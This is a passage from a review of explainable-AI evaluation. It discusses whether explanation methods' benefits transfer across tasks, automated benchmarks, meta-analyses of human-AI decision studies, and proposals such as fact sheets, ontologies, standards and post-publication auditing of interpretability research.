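The redundant parameters also prevent an analyst from working out what to call the factors from the data alone. The analyst can rotate the factors, replacing each with a mixture of the old ones, without changing any prediction. Suppose a task has the values (3, 1) and a method has the values (2, 4), so the predicted gain is 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10. After one rotation, the task becomes (2.6, −1.8) and the method becomes (4.4, 0.8), and the predicted gain is 11.44 − 1.44, still 10. If the original factors were time pressure and expertise, each new factor is a mixture of the two, but both sets of factors fit the data equally well.

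Doshi-Velez and Kim expected researchers to deal with this by repeatedly guessing why certain tasks or methods had similar values and checking each guess. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) instead starts by asking people about the factors, as a separate step that guides the design of the explanation.

Filling the matrix from published studies would take less work, but results from different laboratories differ in more than task and method. In *Are Explanations Helpful*, Wang and Yin (2021) described earlier comparisons of explanations as incomplete and mixed. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a 2024 survey by Rong and colleagues, who found that user studies often disagreed about trust, understanding and performance, and attributed this mostly to differences in how researchers ran the evaluations. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable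 AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) also found many contradictions, which they attributed to gaps in understanding the tasks. They criticized researchers for describing tasks inadequately and testing too little with the intended users.

A cell can end up in the wrong row when one team copies a result from another. Chen and colleagues took their human results for forward simulation from Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). The figures match Hase and Bansal's averages for tabular data, but those averages combine forward simulation with a counterfactual test, in which people predict the model's output for an edited input. Entering them as forward simulation would therefore mix two tasks in one row.

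### The nearest attempts with people

Nobody appears to have built such a matrix from people's performance and factorised it, and most existing studies would contribute little to one. In healthcare, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* lists only four studies that compared several methods, and most of the others used just one. If researchers have tried only one method on a task, a good result might mean that the method is good or that the task is easy to explain.

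Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) came closest in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They tested six attribution methods on three image tasks, with about 30 online workers per condition. In the first task, a model meant to distinguish huskies from wolves relied on the background, such as snow. In the second, a model sorted leaves into two plant families that lay people can't easily tell apart. In the third, a model often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

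In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers and explanations, then predicted its answers on seven new images without explanations. The table shows their accuracy divided by that of people who never saw an explanation, so 1.34 means they were 34% more accurate.

| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
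| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM was the best method for the huskies and wolves and the worst for the foxes. Saliency tied for worst on the huskies and wolves and for best on the leaves. One simple way to test transfer is to predict the ranking on each task from the methods' average scores on the other two. The rank correlation between prediction and result, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 a complete reversal, is about −0.4 for the huskies and wolves, 0 for the leaves and −0.8 for the foxes. The last figure means little, because none of the methods significantly helped with the foxes. Still, choosing a method for any of these tasks by its average score on the other two would have worked no better than choosing at random.

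Colin and colleagues then looked for something that could explain the differences. The best predictor was how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. A heat map that highlights a fox's ears shows people where to look but not what about the ears matters, so it helps little when both kinds of fox have similar ears. Faithfulness, which they measured by erasing the highest-ranked pixels, didn't explain the differences, and the methods that did well on this measure were, if anything, slightly less useful to people. The complexity of the highlighted images gave mixed results.

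This similarity would be a sensible addition to the nine factors in the record. But Colin and colleagues compared several possible predictors using only three tasks, so one predictor might have fitted well by chance. To check this, they would need to use the similarity to predict the results of a fourth task. They also acknowledge that their approach doesn't account for users' expertise in machine learning, so their matrix couldn't reveal a method that helps only experts.

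Hase and Bansal compared five methods on movie reviews and on tabular data about people's incomes, with 32 students who gave 2,166 answers. LIME raised accuracy by 11 points on the tabular data but by only 1 point on the reviews. The ranking of all five methods almost reversed between the two, with a rank correlation of −0.9. These results are not strong evidence that the type of data matters, because the confidence intervals were roughly ±9 to ±13 points. The two estimates for LIME differ by about 10 points, with an interval from −3 to 23 if they are treated as independent, so the difference could be due to chance.

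The clearest reversal is in Chen and colleagues' own experiments. People did much better with LIME than with SHAP when judging the effect of increasing an input, but much better with SHAP when looking for a data error. Both differences were statistically significant. The first task concerns single cases and the second concerns the whole model, which fits the hypothesis that scope matters. But people also saw explanations for 1,000 cases at once in the second task, so scope wasn't the only difference.

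### What automated benchmarks can show

Cells are much easier to fill when the evaluation doesn't involve people. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) scored six attribution methods on eight data sets and 16 models, using 11 measures of faithfulness, stability and fairness. One measure was the share of the truly most important features that a method also ranked among the most important. These scores are enough to check whether a method's score on one data set predicts its score on another, and for two of the simplest models it largely does.

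| Method | Credit data | Income data |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| SHAP | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Random scores | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The perfect scores are not very impressive, because these models were logistic regressions, whose slopes are always proportional to their weights. The weights presumably served as the correct answer, so a method based on slopes could hardly fail. SHAP measures something else, and the table doesn't show that it is useless to people. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, SHAP was the better of the two methods for finding the data error.

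*EXACT* (2024) objects that common tests of faithfulness and robustness favour explanations that give high scores to suppressors, which are features that have no link to the outcome itself but help a model cancel out noise in another feature. For example, a model might use a room's temperature to correct readings from a faulty thermometer. An engineer checking the model would want to know this, but a doctor might wrongly conclude that warm rooms cause fever. Whether the high score is an error therefore depends on the task, which automated benchmarks usually leave out.

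Newer benchmarks cover more ground but have the same limit. *DocXEval* (2026) ranks methods for explaining models that read documents, then averages the ranks over all combinations of data set and model. A test of transfer needs the separate ranks, which the average hides. A method that comes first in half the combinations and ninth in the other half gets the same average as one that always comes fifth. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) keeps more of this information. It groups tasks by characteristics, such as whether the relevant signs are spread over several brain regions, and compares the methods' scores in each group. Researchers could use the same design in studies with people.

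For *XAI-Arena* (2026), language models rated five explanation methods, giving nearly 10,000 ratings for each quality. They rated local methods higher for suitability to the task and global methods higher for faithfulness. Because these ratings are opinions about explanations, they can suggest which cells of the matrix to test but can't fill them. *CoAX* (2026) is more relevant to the matrix because it models how individual people reason from an explanation to a guess about the AI model's output. If a model fitted to people's answers on some tasks could predict their answers on another, researchers could estimate cells before running the studies needed to fill them.

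### Arguing from the use case to the method

Before their work on simulated users, part of the same team proposed a way to match methods to tasks without a matrix. In *Moving from Mythos to Diagnostics*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) compare explanation methods to medical tests and argue that each method should answer one narrow question about a model. An X-ray can reveal a broken bone and a heart monitor an irregular rhythm, but neither shows whether a patient is healthy.

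The taxonomy sorts these questions into eight "technical objectives". They cover four questions, each applied to one case or a small region and then to the model as a whole: which features matter, what change would alter the output, how the model behaves in some region of inputs, and which training examples influenced it. The taxonomy also includes use cases, which researchers and users narrow down together until each is specific enough to test.

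In their main example, a data scientist wants to debug a model that finds objects in photographs. "Debugging" is too broad, so she and a researcher narrow it to finding out whether the model detects tennis rackets by looking for the people holding them. They then proceed in steps:

1. They check that ordinary tools can't solve the problem.
2. They argue for a type of explanation. Here they choose feature attribution, because it should show whether the person or the racket mattered.
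3. They test whether each candidate method is faithful in the sense it claims to be.
4. They train models with and without the fault, and have software check whether the explanations point to the person more often in the faulty ones.
5. They ask data scientists to pick out the faulty models using the explanations.

Testing in this order saves money because a method that fails a cheap test never reaches the expensive one. If scores on the cheap tests predict the data scientists' success, other teams can use those scores with more confidence for the same use case. However, the example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often the arguments in step 2 would lead to the right method.

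Chen, Li and colleagues warned against reading SHAP's scores as slopes, because a feature can be important without the output rising when the feature does. In their later experiments, Chen and colleagues expected LIME to beat SHAP when people had to judge the effect of increasing an input, since LIME fits a local formula that does contain slopes. It did, and people using SHAP did no better than guessing. This is encouraging because Chen and colleagues correctly predicted how the two methods would rank on a new task from what the methods compute. But it is only one comparison, and we can't tell from the argument how the ranking would change if the users were experts or had only ten seconds.

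*iSee* (2024) relies on past cases instead of arguments. A designer describes a system and its users, and the software retrieves explanation strategies that worked in similar cases. The designer tries one on a sample of users, revises it, and adds the result to the collection. This resembles collaborative filtering, except that similarity is based on the designer's description, so the software can suggest strategies for a new task before anybody has tested any on it. However, designers add a strategy once it satisfies their users, so the collection will probably contain few failures, making it hard to learn which strategies to avoid.

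### What would count as a pass

The factors would pass a fair test if researchers fixed them in advance and used them to predict how methods would rank on a task they had left out. Ordinary matrix factorisation can't take this test, because it works out a task's values from its results and a new task has none. The classification record gets around this by describing the task beforehand. The model becomes:

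M ≈ XWZᵀ

X contains the recorded factors for the tasks, Z contains those for the methods, and only W has to be learned. If each factor is a single number, four task factors and five method factors give 20 weights in W, one for each pairing, however many tasks and methods there are. One weight might describe how the benefit of showing fewer chunks changes with the time available. Rotation is no longer a problem either, because the factors have names from the start.

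A test could run as follows:

1. Researchers publish the factors, the coding rules and the model before collecting any results.
2. Coders who don't know the results fill in the records for every task and method.
3. The researchers measure every method on every task using the same procedure, including a group with no explanation.
4. They leave out one task, fit the model to the others, and predict the ranking of the methods on the missing task. They repeat this for each task.
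5. They compare the predictions with those of a simpler rule that ranks methods by their average on the other tasks.

The simpler rule matters because some methods may just be better than others. If so, a model could predict rankings well even if its task factors contributed nothing. In Colin and colleagues' data this rule did badly, so the factors could improve on it.

The researchers would need to predict results well on several tasks, because with six methods a rank correlation has to reach about 0.83 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. They should give little weight to the order of methods whose results are nearly equal, since that order might change if they repeated the experiment. The tasks also have to differ in ways that matter. Predicting results for one lending task from three others would be weak evidence that the factors work on a hospital ward.

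Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested testing the factors on simplified tasks first. Lage and colleagues followed this suggestion and tested whether the same features of an explanation slow people down across different tasks and settings. The same two changes caused the longest delays with both meals and medicines, although the researchers had built the two settings to be alike. Colin and colleagues spent about $50 per cell, so testing 100 cells on simplified tasks would cost roughly $5,000. The full matrix would cost $400,000 if it took 4,000 expert sessions at $100 each. If the factors failed to predict results on the simplified tasks, that would be a good reason not to build the full matrix. If they succeeded, it would be worth testing a few cells with experts, starting with those where the factors and the simpler rule predict different winners.

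## Using the records to cite, compare and pool studies

Even if the factors never predict results on new tasks, researchers can use records of past studies to find related work, check whether two studies are comparable, and decide which results to combine.

### Finding work that shares a need

Suppose the team behind the ward alert wants to know what happens when busy people see an explanation. A search for "feature attribution" and "nurses" would return other hospital studies of similar methods. A search for studies of people who have no machine-learning training and decide about one case at a time could also return an experiment by Carton and colleagues on toxic social media comments. Doshi-Velez and Kim linked the same two settings in their example of a shared need.

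*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by Carton and colleagues in which an AI predicted whether each comment was toxic and highlighted the words or passages that suggested it was. The highlights didn't significantly change people's accuracy, but people who saw them tended to miss more toxic comments and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones. Carton and colleagues suspected that people paid less attention to the text outside the highlights. A nurse who sees five attributions might likewise overlook a sign that isn't among them. The ward team would therefore have a good reason, which it might not have found in the hospital studies, to count missed emergencies and false alarms separately.

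Keyword searches can miss many relevant studies. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) searched three databases for experiments on whether explanations improve decisions, using terms that included types of explanation and the names LIME and SHAP. The counts in his flow diagram imply that only 10 of the 27 articles he included came from the databases, while the other 17 came from following citations to and from articles he had already found. Some of the 17 may not have been in the databases at all, so that number may overstate how many the search missed because of wording. Following citations also misses any relevant study that no article in the chain has cited.

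A search of records would miss studies too, because coding errors compound across fields. If each field is 90% accurate and errors are independent, a search on three fields will find only about 73% of the relevant studies. It's therefore better to search on the one or two fields that matter most, then narrow the results by reading.

### What citation studies have measured

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, studied how interpretability research influences the rest of natural language processing (NLP). They collected every paper from two leading NLP conferences between 2018 and 2023, along with the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, for a total of 185,384. They also surveyed 138 NLP researchers and practitioners and labelled the themes of more than 550 papers.

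One study defined interpretability broadly, to include any analysis that aims at a deeper understanding of NLP systems. It found that a random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same year. Most citations of interpretability papers came from papers on other subjects, and 60% of the survey respondents who didn't work on interpretability said that interpretability work gave them research ideas.

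Interpretability research had less influence on the most prominent work. Of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability, 28 were not highly influenced by any interpretability paper, according to ratings from the database Semantic Scholar. Researchers cited the leading interpretability papers mostly as background, and less often because they had used a method or compared results.

Software assigned subjects to most papers in the citation graph, with 78% and 88% accuracy on two test sets, so some citations counted as coming from outside interpretability may have come from inside it. Mosbach and colleagues checked their findings using only papers whose subject the conferences had recorded, which reduces this concern. A bigger limitation is that their starting set excluded the large machine-learning conferences and the blogs where much mechanistic work appears.

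None of this shows whether a shared taxonomy would improve citation. A citation graph records only the citations researchers made, so it doesn't show when two papers address the same need without citing each other. Mosbach and colleagues also didn't compare papers that used common terms with papers that didn't. In their survey, 25% of the answers about what was missing from interpretability research mentioned a unified understanding, but the respondent they quote wanted more general findings about models, which categories alone can't supply. The 10% of answers that mentioned a lack of consensus on reliable methods are closer to the problem a taxonomy addresses.

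Coders could test this directly by searching the records for earlier studies with the same need and task as each published paper, then asking its authors which of the uncited ones they would have wanted to cite. Suppose the search found 20 studies, 6 of which the paper had cited. If the authors wanted 5 of the other 14, the records would have raised the number of useful citations from 6 to 11. If they wanted none, a shared need and task would have been too loose a connection to help.

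### Comparing two studies field by field

Comparing two studies takes four steps:

1. Write down the conclusion that the comparison is supposed to support.
2. Mark each field of the two records as same, different or unknown. A field that is blank in both records is unknown, because the studies may still have differed on it.
3. Check that both studies compared the explanation with the same alternative. An explained prediction can easily beat no help at all, even if the explanation adds nothing to the prediction.
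4. Limit the conclusion to what the marks allow. If only one field differs, it is a plausible cause of the different results. If several differ, the comparison can't separate them, and it can't rule out an unknown field either.

The two experiments in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) make a good example because they are so similar. In both, some people decided alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an "anchor", a rule that is enough to fix the prediction whatever the values of the other features. The entries below come from Schemmer and colleagues' summary of the experiments.

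| Field | Reoffending | Income | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Will a defendant reoffend within two years? | Is a person's income above a threshold? | Different |
| People tested | Online participants, 50 per group | Online participants, 50 per group | Same |
| Scope | One person | One person | Same |
| Form of explanation | Anchor rule | Anchor rule | Same |
| Length of the rules, time available | Blank | Blank | Unknown |
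| Accuracy alone | 63.7% | 64.0% | Nearly the same |
| Accuracy with the prediction | 63.9% | 70.0% | Different |
| Accuracy with the prediction and rule | 60.0% | 73.0% | The result to explain |

The rules lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on reoffending and raised it by 3.0 on income. The gap of 6.9 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 12, so it probably isn't due to chance. A reader can conclude that the same form of explanation had different effects on the two decisions, but not that the decisions themselves caused the difference. The AI's predictions helped people with income and hardly helped with reoffending, so the AI may have been more useful in the income experiment. The rules may also have been longer in the reoffending experiment.

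*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests a field that the record lacks, for the most that explanations could improve people's decisions. It re-analysed two studies in which an AI helped people classify texts. Explanations reliably improved people's decisions about whether a text was deceptive, but made little difference when people judged its sentiment. The re-analysis estimated how much an ideal decision-maker who already knew the participants' answers could gain from the explanations. For sentiment, the estimated gain was almost zero, so participants could hardly have benefited however well they understood the explanations.

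Estimating this quantity requires the study's data, but any paper could report people's accuracy without help as a rough substitute. In experiments on similar tasks in Schemmer and colleagues' set, people working alone got 60% right when looking for fake hotel reviews and between 82% and 88% when judging the sentiment of beer and book reviews. A reader who saw those figures in two records would be less surprised that explanations helped more with the fake reviews.

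### Effect sizes, heterogeneity and moderators

Comparison works for a few studies at a time, but a meta-analysis combines many, so the analyst must first put their results on a common scale. The usual choice is the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. In the meal experiment, people averaged 74% with explanations and 68% with the AI's answers alone, and the standard deviation was about 12 points. The effect size was therefore 6/12, or 0.5. The meta-analyses described below use Hedges' g, a version that corrects for how small samples tend to exaggerate effects.

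The analyst then averages the effect sizes, giving more weight to more precise studies. Suppose six studies compare an explanation with no explanation, and each effect size has a variance of 0.04, about what two groups of 50 people would give. Because the variances are equal, all six studies get equal weight.

| Study | Evaluation level | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| A | Human-grounded | 0.5 |
| B | Human-grounded | 0.6 |
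| C | Human-grounded | 0.4 |
| D | Application-grounded | 0.0 |
| E | Application-grounded | 0.1 |
| F | Application-grounded | −0.1 |

The pooled mean is 0.25. Heterogeneity is the variation between results that sampling error doesn't account for. To measure it, the analyst squares each study's distance from the mean, divides by the variance, and adds up the results:

Q = 0.415 / 0.04 ≈ 10.4

If all six studies had the same true effect, Q would average 5, one less than the number of studies. The statistic I² expresses the excess as a share of Q:

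I² = (10.4 − 5) / 10.4 ≈ 52%

About half of the variation therefore seems to reflect real differences between the studies. Splitting them by evaluation level gives a mean of 0.5 for the human-grounded studies and 0.0 for the application-grounded ones, and I² falls to zero within each group. Evaluation level is a moderator, with a difference of 0.50 between the groups (95% confidence interval roughly 0.18 to 0.82). The pooled mean of 0.25 should not reassure a hospital, because the three studies of real tasks found no benefit on average.

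Suppose a coder swaps the labels of studies B and F. The human-grounded group becomes 0.5, −0.1 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.27, and the application-grounded group becomes 0.0, 0.1 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.23. The difference falls from 0.50 to 0.03, and the analyst would conclude that the evaluation level doesn't matter. The pooled mean and the overall I² stay the same, so neither reveals the mistake. The only warning is that I² within each group rises from zero to 61%, and the analyst could easily attribute that to some factor nobody recorded. If the coder mislabelled only study B, the difference would still fall to 0.30.

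Such errors are quite likely for this field, as the disagreement over classifying the meal experiments showed. Besides reporting kappa for the field, an analyst should repeat the calculation with every doubtful label changed and publish both results. If the conclusion depends on the labels of one or two studies, readers need to know which ones.

### What the published meta-analyses found

Schemmer et al. and Haag asked whether explanations improve people's accuracy on classification tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, asked more broadly whether a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. The table gives effect sizes with 95% confidence intervals.

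| | Schemmer and colleagues | Vaccaro and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included | 9 articles | 74 papers | 27 articles |
| AI with explanations, compared with AI alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | Not pooled separately | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| AI help, compared with no help | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Person and AI, compared with the better of the two | Not pooled | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | Not pooled |
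| Main moderators coded | Data type | Eleven, including task type and presence of an explanation | Explanation type, risk of bias |

"AI help" always included some form of explanation in the analyses by Schemmer and colleagues and by Haag, but often didn't in the one by Vaccaro and colleagues. The figures in that row are similar, so people seem to benefit mostly from the AI's predictions rather than its explanations.

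The benefit of adding an explanation is small. If individual accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.09 is less than one percentage point. Even this may be an overestimate, because the effect was 0.28 in studies that Haag rated at high risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting, but only 0.05 in studies at low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average effect dropped to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

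Even if the average effect is small, explanations could still help a lot in some settings. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in another study could lie between −0.59 and 0.74. Haag's larger collection makes large benefits in some settings less likely. When he removed five extreme results out of 68, the average hardly changed, but I² fell from 50% to 15%. Most of the remaining results are therefore compatible with one small effect, and the five exceptions would be good places to look for tasks on which explanations matter.

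Vaccaro and colleagues found much more variation, with an I² of 97.7% when comparing human-AI combinations with the better of the person or the AI alone. The strongest moderator was which of the two did better alone. Combinations beat both when the person was better (an effect of 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Combinations also did worse on tasks with a fixed set of options (−0.27) than on tasks that involved creating something (0.19).

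They tested each of the eleven moderators separately, which calls for some caution. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 43% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level. A simple correction for eleven tests lowers the p-value threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0045. The p-value for relative performance is well below that threshold, while the p-value for task type, 0.006, is just above it.

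Neither the presence of an AI explanation nor the type of participant made a significant difference. But explanations were coded only as present or absent, so a two-word highlight and a page of rules got the same value. The result therefore can't show that all explanations are equally useless.

### What they could not code

Schemmer and colleagues wanted to compare types of explanation but had too few studies. Haag had enough, and found effects of 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, but the differences were not significant. He concluded that the type alone doesn't explain why results vary, and suggested that an explanation has to suit the mental work a task requires. To test this, he would have needed data on task factors as well as the type of explanation.

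Papers often didn't supply the details needed to compare studies. Haag couldn't analyse the AI's accuracy, the validity of the explanations, or users' trust and knowledge of AI, because most studies didn't report these or hardly differed on them. All of Schemmer and colleagues' studies recruited people online, so they couldn't compare experts with lay people. None of the three meta-analyses used the need for explanation or the time available as a moderator, so they leave open whether explanations help hurried people less and whether they help more when a problem is harder to specify.

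The evaluation level is missing for another reason. Haag excluded studies in which people predicted what a model would do, and Schemmer and colleagues also restricted their analysis to studies in which people made the decision. Averaging the two tasks would have made little sense, but as a result we can't use either analysis to learn whether results on simplified tasks resemble results on real ones. The contrast in the six invented studies has no published counterpart in either analysis.

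The analysts needed each group's average, standard deviation and number of participants to calculate an effect size, and they had to leave out studies when these were missing. Schemmer and colleagues found 33 relevant articles but could use only 9, partly because they restricted the tasks and designs and partly because some articles lacked these figures. Haag asked authors for missing standard deviations, but eight never replied. The classification record has no place for these figures, so anyone hoping to pool studies should add them, along with the alternative that the explanation was compared with.

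Schemmer and colleagues recommend *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of empirical studies by Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), as a foundation for collecting data on what makes combinations of people and AI work. A survey of study designs can help an analyst decide which fields to collect, but the analyst still needs effect sizes to find out which of the recorded features change the results.

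The categories that the analysts did code are not always compatible. Suppose an AI gives a prediction with a confidence score of 80%. Schemmer and colleagues counted that kind of score as an explanation. Haag counted some predictions with confidence scores as AI help without an explanation, which put them in the baseline that explanations were compared with. Vaccaro and colleagues coded confidence and explanation as separate moderators. Only this third choice lets a reader regroup the results.

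Haag also put anchors in the same category as counterfactual explanations, although he describes the two as logical opposites. For a refused loan, an anchor might be "three late payments mean refusal, whatever your income", while a counterfactual explanation might be "with one late payment you would have got the loan". If anchors lowered accuracy and counterfactual explanations raised it, their combined effect could easily be near −0.02.

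Labels can also conflict within a single survey. Gambetti and colleagues report that over 80% of the 31 clinical studies they surveyed used post-hoc, model-agnostic methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM, but their taxonomy lists Grad-CAM as model-specific. The figure may be right for post-hoc methods, but an analyst couldn't use it as the share of studies that used model-agnostic ones.

### When moderators vary together

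One objection to moderator analysis is that studies that differ in one way usually differ in others. Suppose the three human-grounded studies in the invented example explained the AI's answer with similar past cases, while the three application-grounded ones used feature attributions. The difference of 0.50 could then come from the evaluation level or the form of the explanation, and no re-analysis of those six studies could separate the two. Random assignment within each study doesn't solve this, because nobody randomly assigned the studies to evaluation levels.

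Schemmer and colleagues found that, compared with people working alone, people with an explained AI did much better on text (0.72) but no better on tables of data (0.01). All eight results for tables came from two articles, so something else about those articles could explain the difference. The comparison also includes the benefit of the AI's predictions, which may have been better for text.

One of the two articles, by Liu and colleagues, allows a partial check because it used similar explanations for tables and text. Its six effects on tables ranged from −0.22 to 0.08, and its three effects on text from 0.62 to 0.69. Differences between research teams can't explain this gap. But the decisions also differed, because the tables described defendants and the text consisted of biographies from which people guessed a profession. Carton and colleagues' three results, also on text, were all slightly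 negative.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that comes closer to isolating a moderator, because it used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds from pictures, people alone got 81%, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. This fits the idea that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Reviews and birds differ in other ways, so a stricter test would train some people to recognise the birds and leave others untrained.

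The best reply to the objection is that researchers can use moderators to decide which experiments to run first. In the invented example, the easiest experiment would keep the simplified task and vary only the form of the explanation. With 64 volunteers seeing past cases and 64 seeing attributions, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5. If they found one, the form could account for the whole gap between the two groups of studies.

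If they found no difference, they would have a reason to test the evaluation level itself. That test would need four groups, with and without the explanation on both the simplified task and the real one. Detecting a difference of 0.5 between the two effects would require about 125 people in each group, or about 500 in total, half of them nurses.

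## Getting a taxonomy adopted and keeping it current

The meta-analyses in the previous section left out studies and possible moderators because authors hadn't reported enough detail. They could have supplied it in minutes, but an analyst who needs it years later has to email them and may not get a reply. Researchers have proposed several ways to collect this information from authors when they report their studies, but there is little evidence that most of these have been used beyond the teams that proposed them.

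### Fact sheets, cards and checklists

In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2019) proposed that every explanation method come with a five-part fact sheet. The functional part includes which models the method works on and how long it takes to run. The operational part describes how people interact with the method and what they need to know beforehand. The other parts cover usability, safety (including how much an explanation leaks about the training data) and validation.

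Authors should also mark whether an entry describes the algorithm or a particular piece of software. For example, a counterfactual method might in theory let a loan applicant explore any change she likes, while the bank's software shows her one fixed sentence. Sokol and Flach want authors to number each version of a sheet so that readers notice updates.

A fact sheet describes a method, whereas a classification record describes a study. Hundreds of studies of LIME could therefore cite one sheet and report only their own settings and participants, which could save a lot of work. But somebody has to write and maintain the sheet. Sokol and Flach filled in the LIME example themselves, although other researchers had invented the method.

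Sarpong and Commey's checklist is for studies that use additive attribution. Its ten items cover what the attribution explains, how the researchers calculated it, and what evidence supports it. A completed one-paragraph example for a credit-risk model lists 14 features and a reference of 1,000 samples from the training data. It also includes a warning that the attributions may understate the joint effect of two features because they are correlated.

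However, the example doesn't fully satisfy the checklist's ninth item, which calls for one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. It gives only a measure of faithfulness. Since even the people who wrote the checklist missed part of an item, a journal that adopts it will need someone other than a paper's author to check the answers. Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal that the research community hasn't ratified.

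Sanchez and Yu offer their TRUST card as an online form covering their five tiers of evidence. The form may be quick to fill in, but the evidence takes time to collect because it can include blinded expert reviews and tests on dozens of data sets. A card with several tiers marked "unaddressed" would still be useful to readers, if authors were willing to publish it.

### Databases, decision trees and ontologies

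Speith suggested two tools for finding methods but left both to future research. The first is a searchable database in which readers could sort methods by any dimension of his taxonomy. A psychologist might start from what an explanation looks like, and an engineer from how the method works. The second is a decision tree that would lead people to a method through a series of questions, perhaps starting with whether the system already exists. He suggested separate trees for different applications, since some methods may be unsuitable where lives are at stake.

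An earlier decision tree by Arya and colleagues became the basis for AI Explainability 360, a software toolkit that recommends methods to its users. Building categories into a tool like this may be the most promising way to spread them, because developers who answer the tree's questions get a recommendation.

Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues object in *Explanation Ontology* (2020) that the tree doesn't define how its terms relate to each other, which makes it hard to extend. Their ontology links an explanation to the knowledge behind it, the recommendation it explains, the user and the user's question. Each term has a permanent web address, and many terms come from older ontologies. The ontology defines nine types of explanation by conditions that software can check.

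A contextual explanation, for instance, must draw on a system's recommendation and on contextual knowledge about the situation or the person's record. Suppose the ward alert also mentioned that the patient had recently moved from intensive care, which the model hadn't used as an input. Once someone had entered those facts, software could label the explanation "contextual". But a person would still have to decide whether the move counted as context, and two people might disagree.

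Chari and colleagues tested the ontology on questions a system designer might ask, such as which types of explanation suit a given user. The ontology has remained in development, and *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) cites a later, general-purpose version. Continued maintenance is a good sign, but it doesn't show that other teams use the ontology to describe their studies.

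### Formal standards

Standards bodies have more authority than a research team, but they have mostly avoided detailed requirements for explanations. In 2025, the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 6254, which sets out objectives and approaches for explaining machine-learning models. It is a technical specification (TS), which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or agreement on a full standard isn't yet possible.

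In 2024, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2894, a guide to the architecture of explainable AI systems. IEEE guides suggest approaches but do not require them. IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, does contain requirements and sets separate levels of transparency for groups such as users and accident investigators.

None of these documents requires researchers to complete a classification record. Regulators could create more demand, but they tend to specify an outcome and leave the terms open to interpretation, as the EU's AI Act does with transparency.

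### Auditing mechanistic interpretability

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) begin *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* with two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right but that their results couldn't be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues want researchers to keep reviewing work after publication, on a shared platform that would gradually turn good practice into guidelines.

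Much of the material would be what they call meta-results, useful findings that rarely become papers, such as replications, negative results and unfinished experiments. In one of their examples, a researcher retested a well-known circuit with a different method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. He reported this in a blog comment, where readers of the original paper would probably never see it. On the platform, the result would have its own page with the code and a link to the claim it affects.

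A claim-dependency graph would show what each claim relies on. A researcher would link the claim to a particular plot, experiment or assumption instead of citing a whole paper, and others could question that link or add to it. If a claim about a circuit depends on three independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true, the claim is about 73% likely to hold. If a new experiment lowers the probability of one assumption to 20%, the probability of the claim falls to about 16%, and the platform could alert everyone following it.

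Such a score is only as reliable as the graph. If the claim also depends on a fourth assumption that nobody has listed, the score will be too high, and it may look more objective than it is. Lan and colleagues accept that no graph will be complete and intend the scores only as suggestions. They would also let researchers keep competing versions of a graph, because people disagree about what a claim depends on.

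Their main worked audit is hypothetical. A hospital uses a language model to flag possible heart attacks from short patient descriptions, and a study claims to have found the components responsible. The auditors define the behaviour, collect the code and data, and check that the altered prompts are realistic and change the model's answers. They then repeat some experiments with new random seeds and get similar results.

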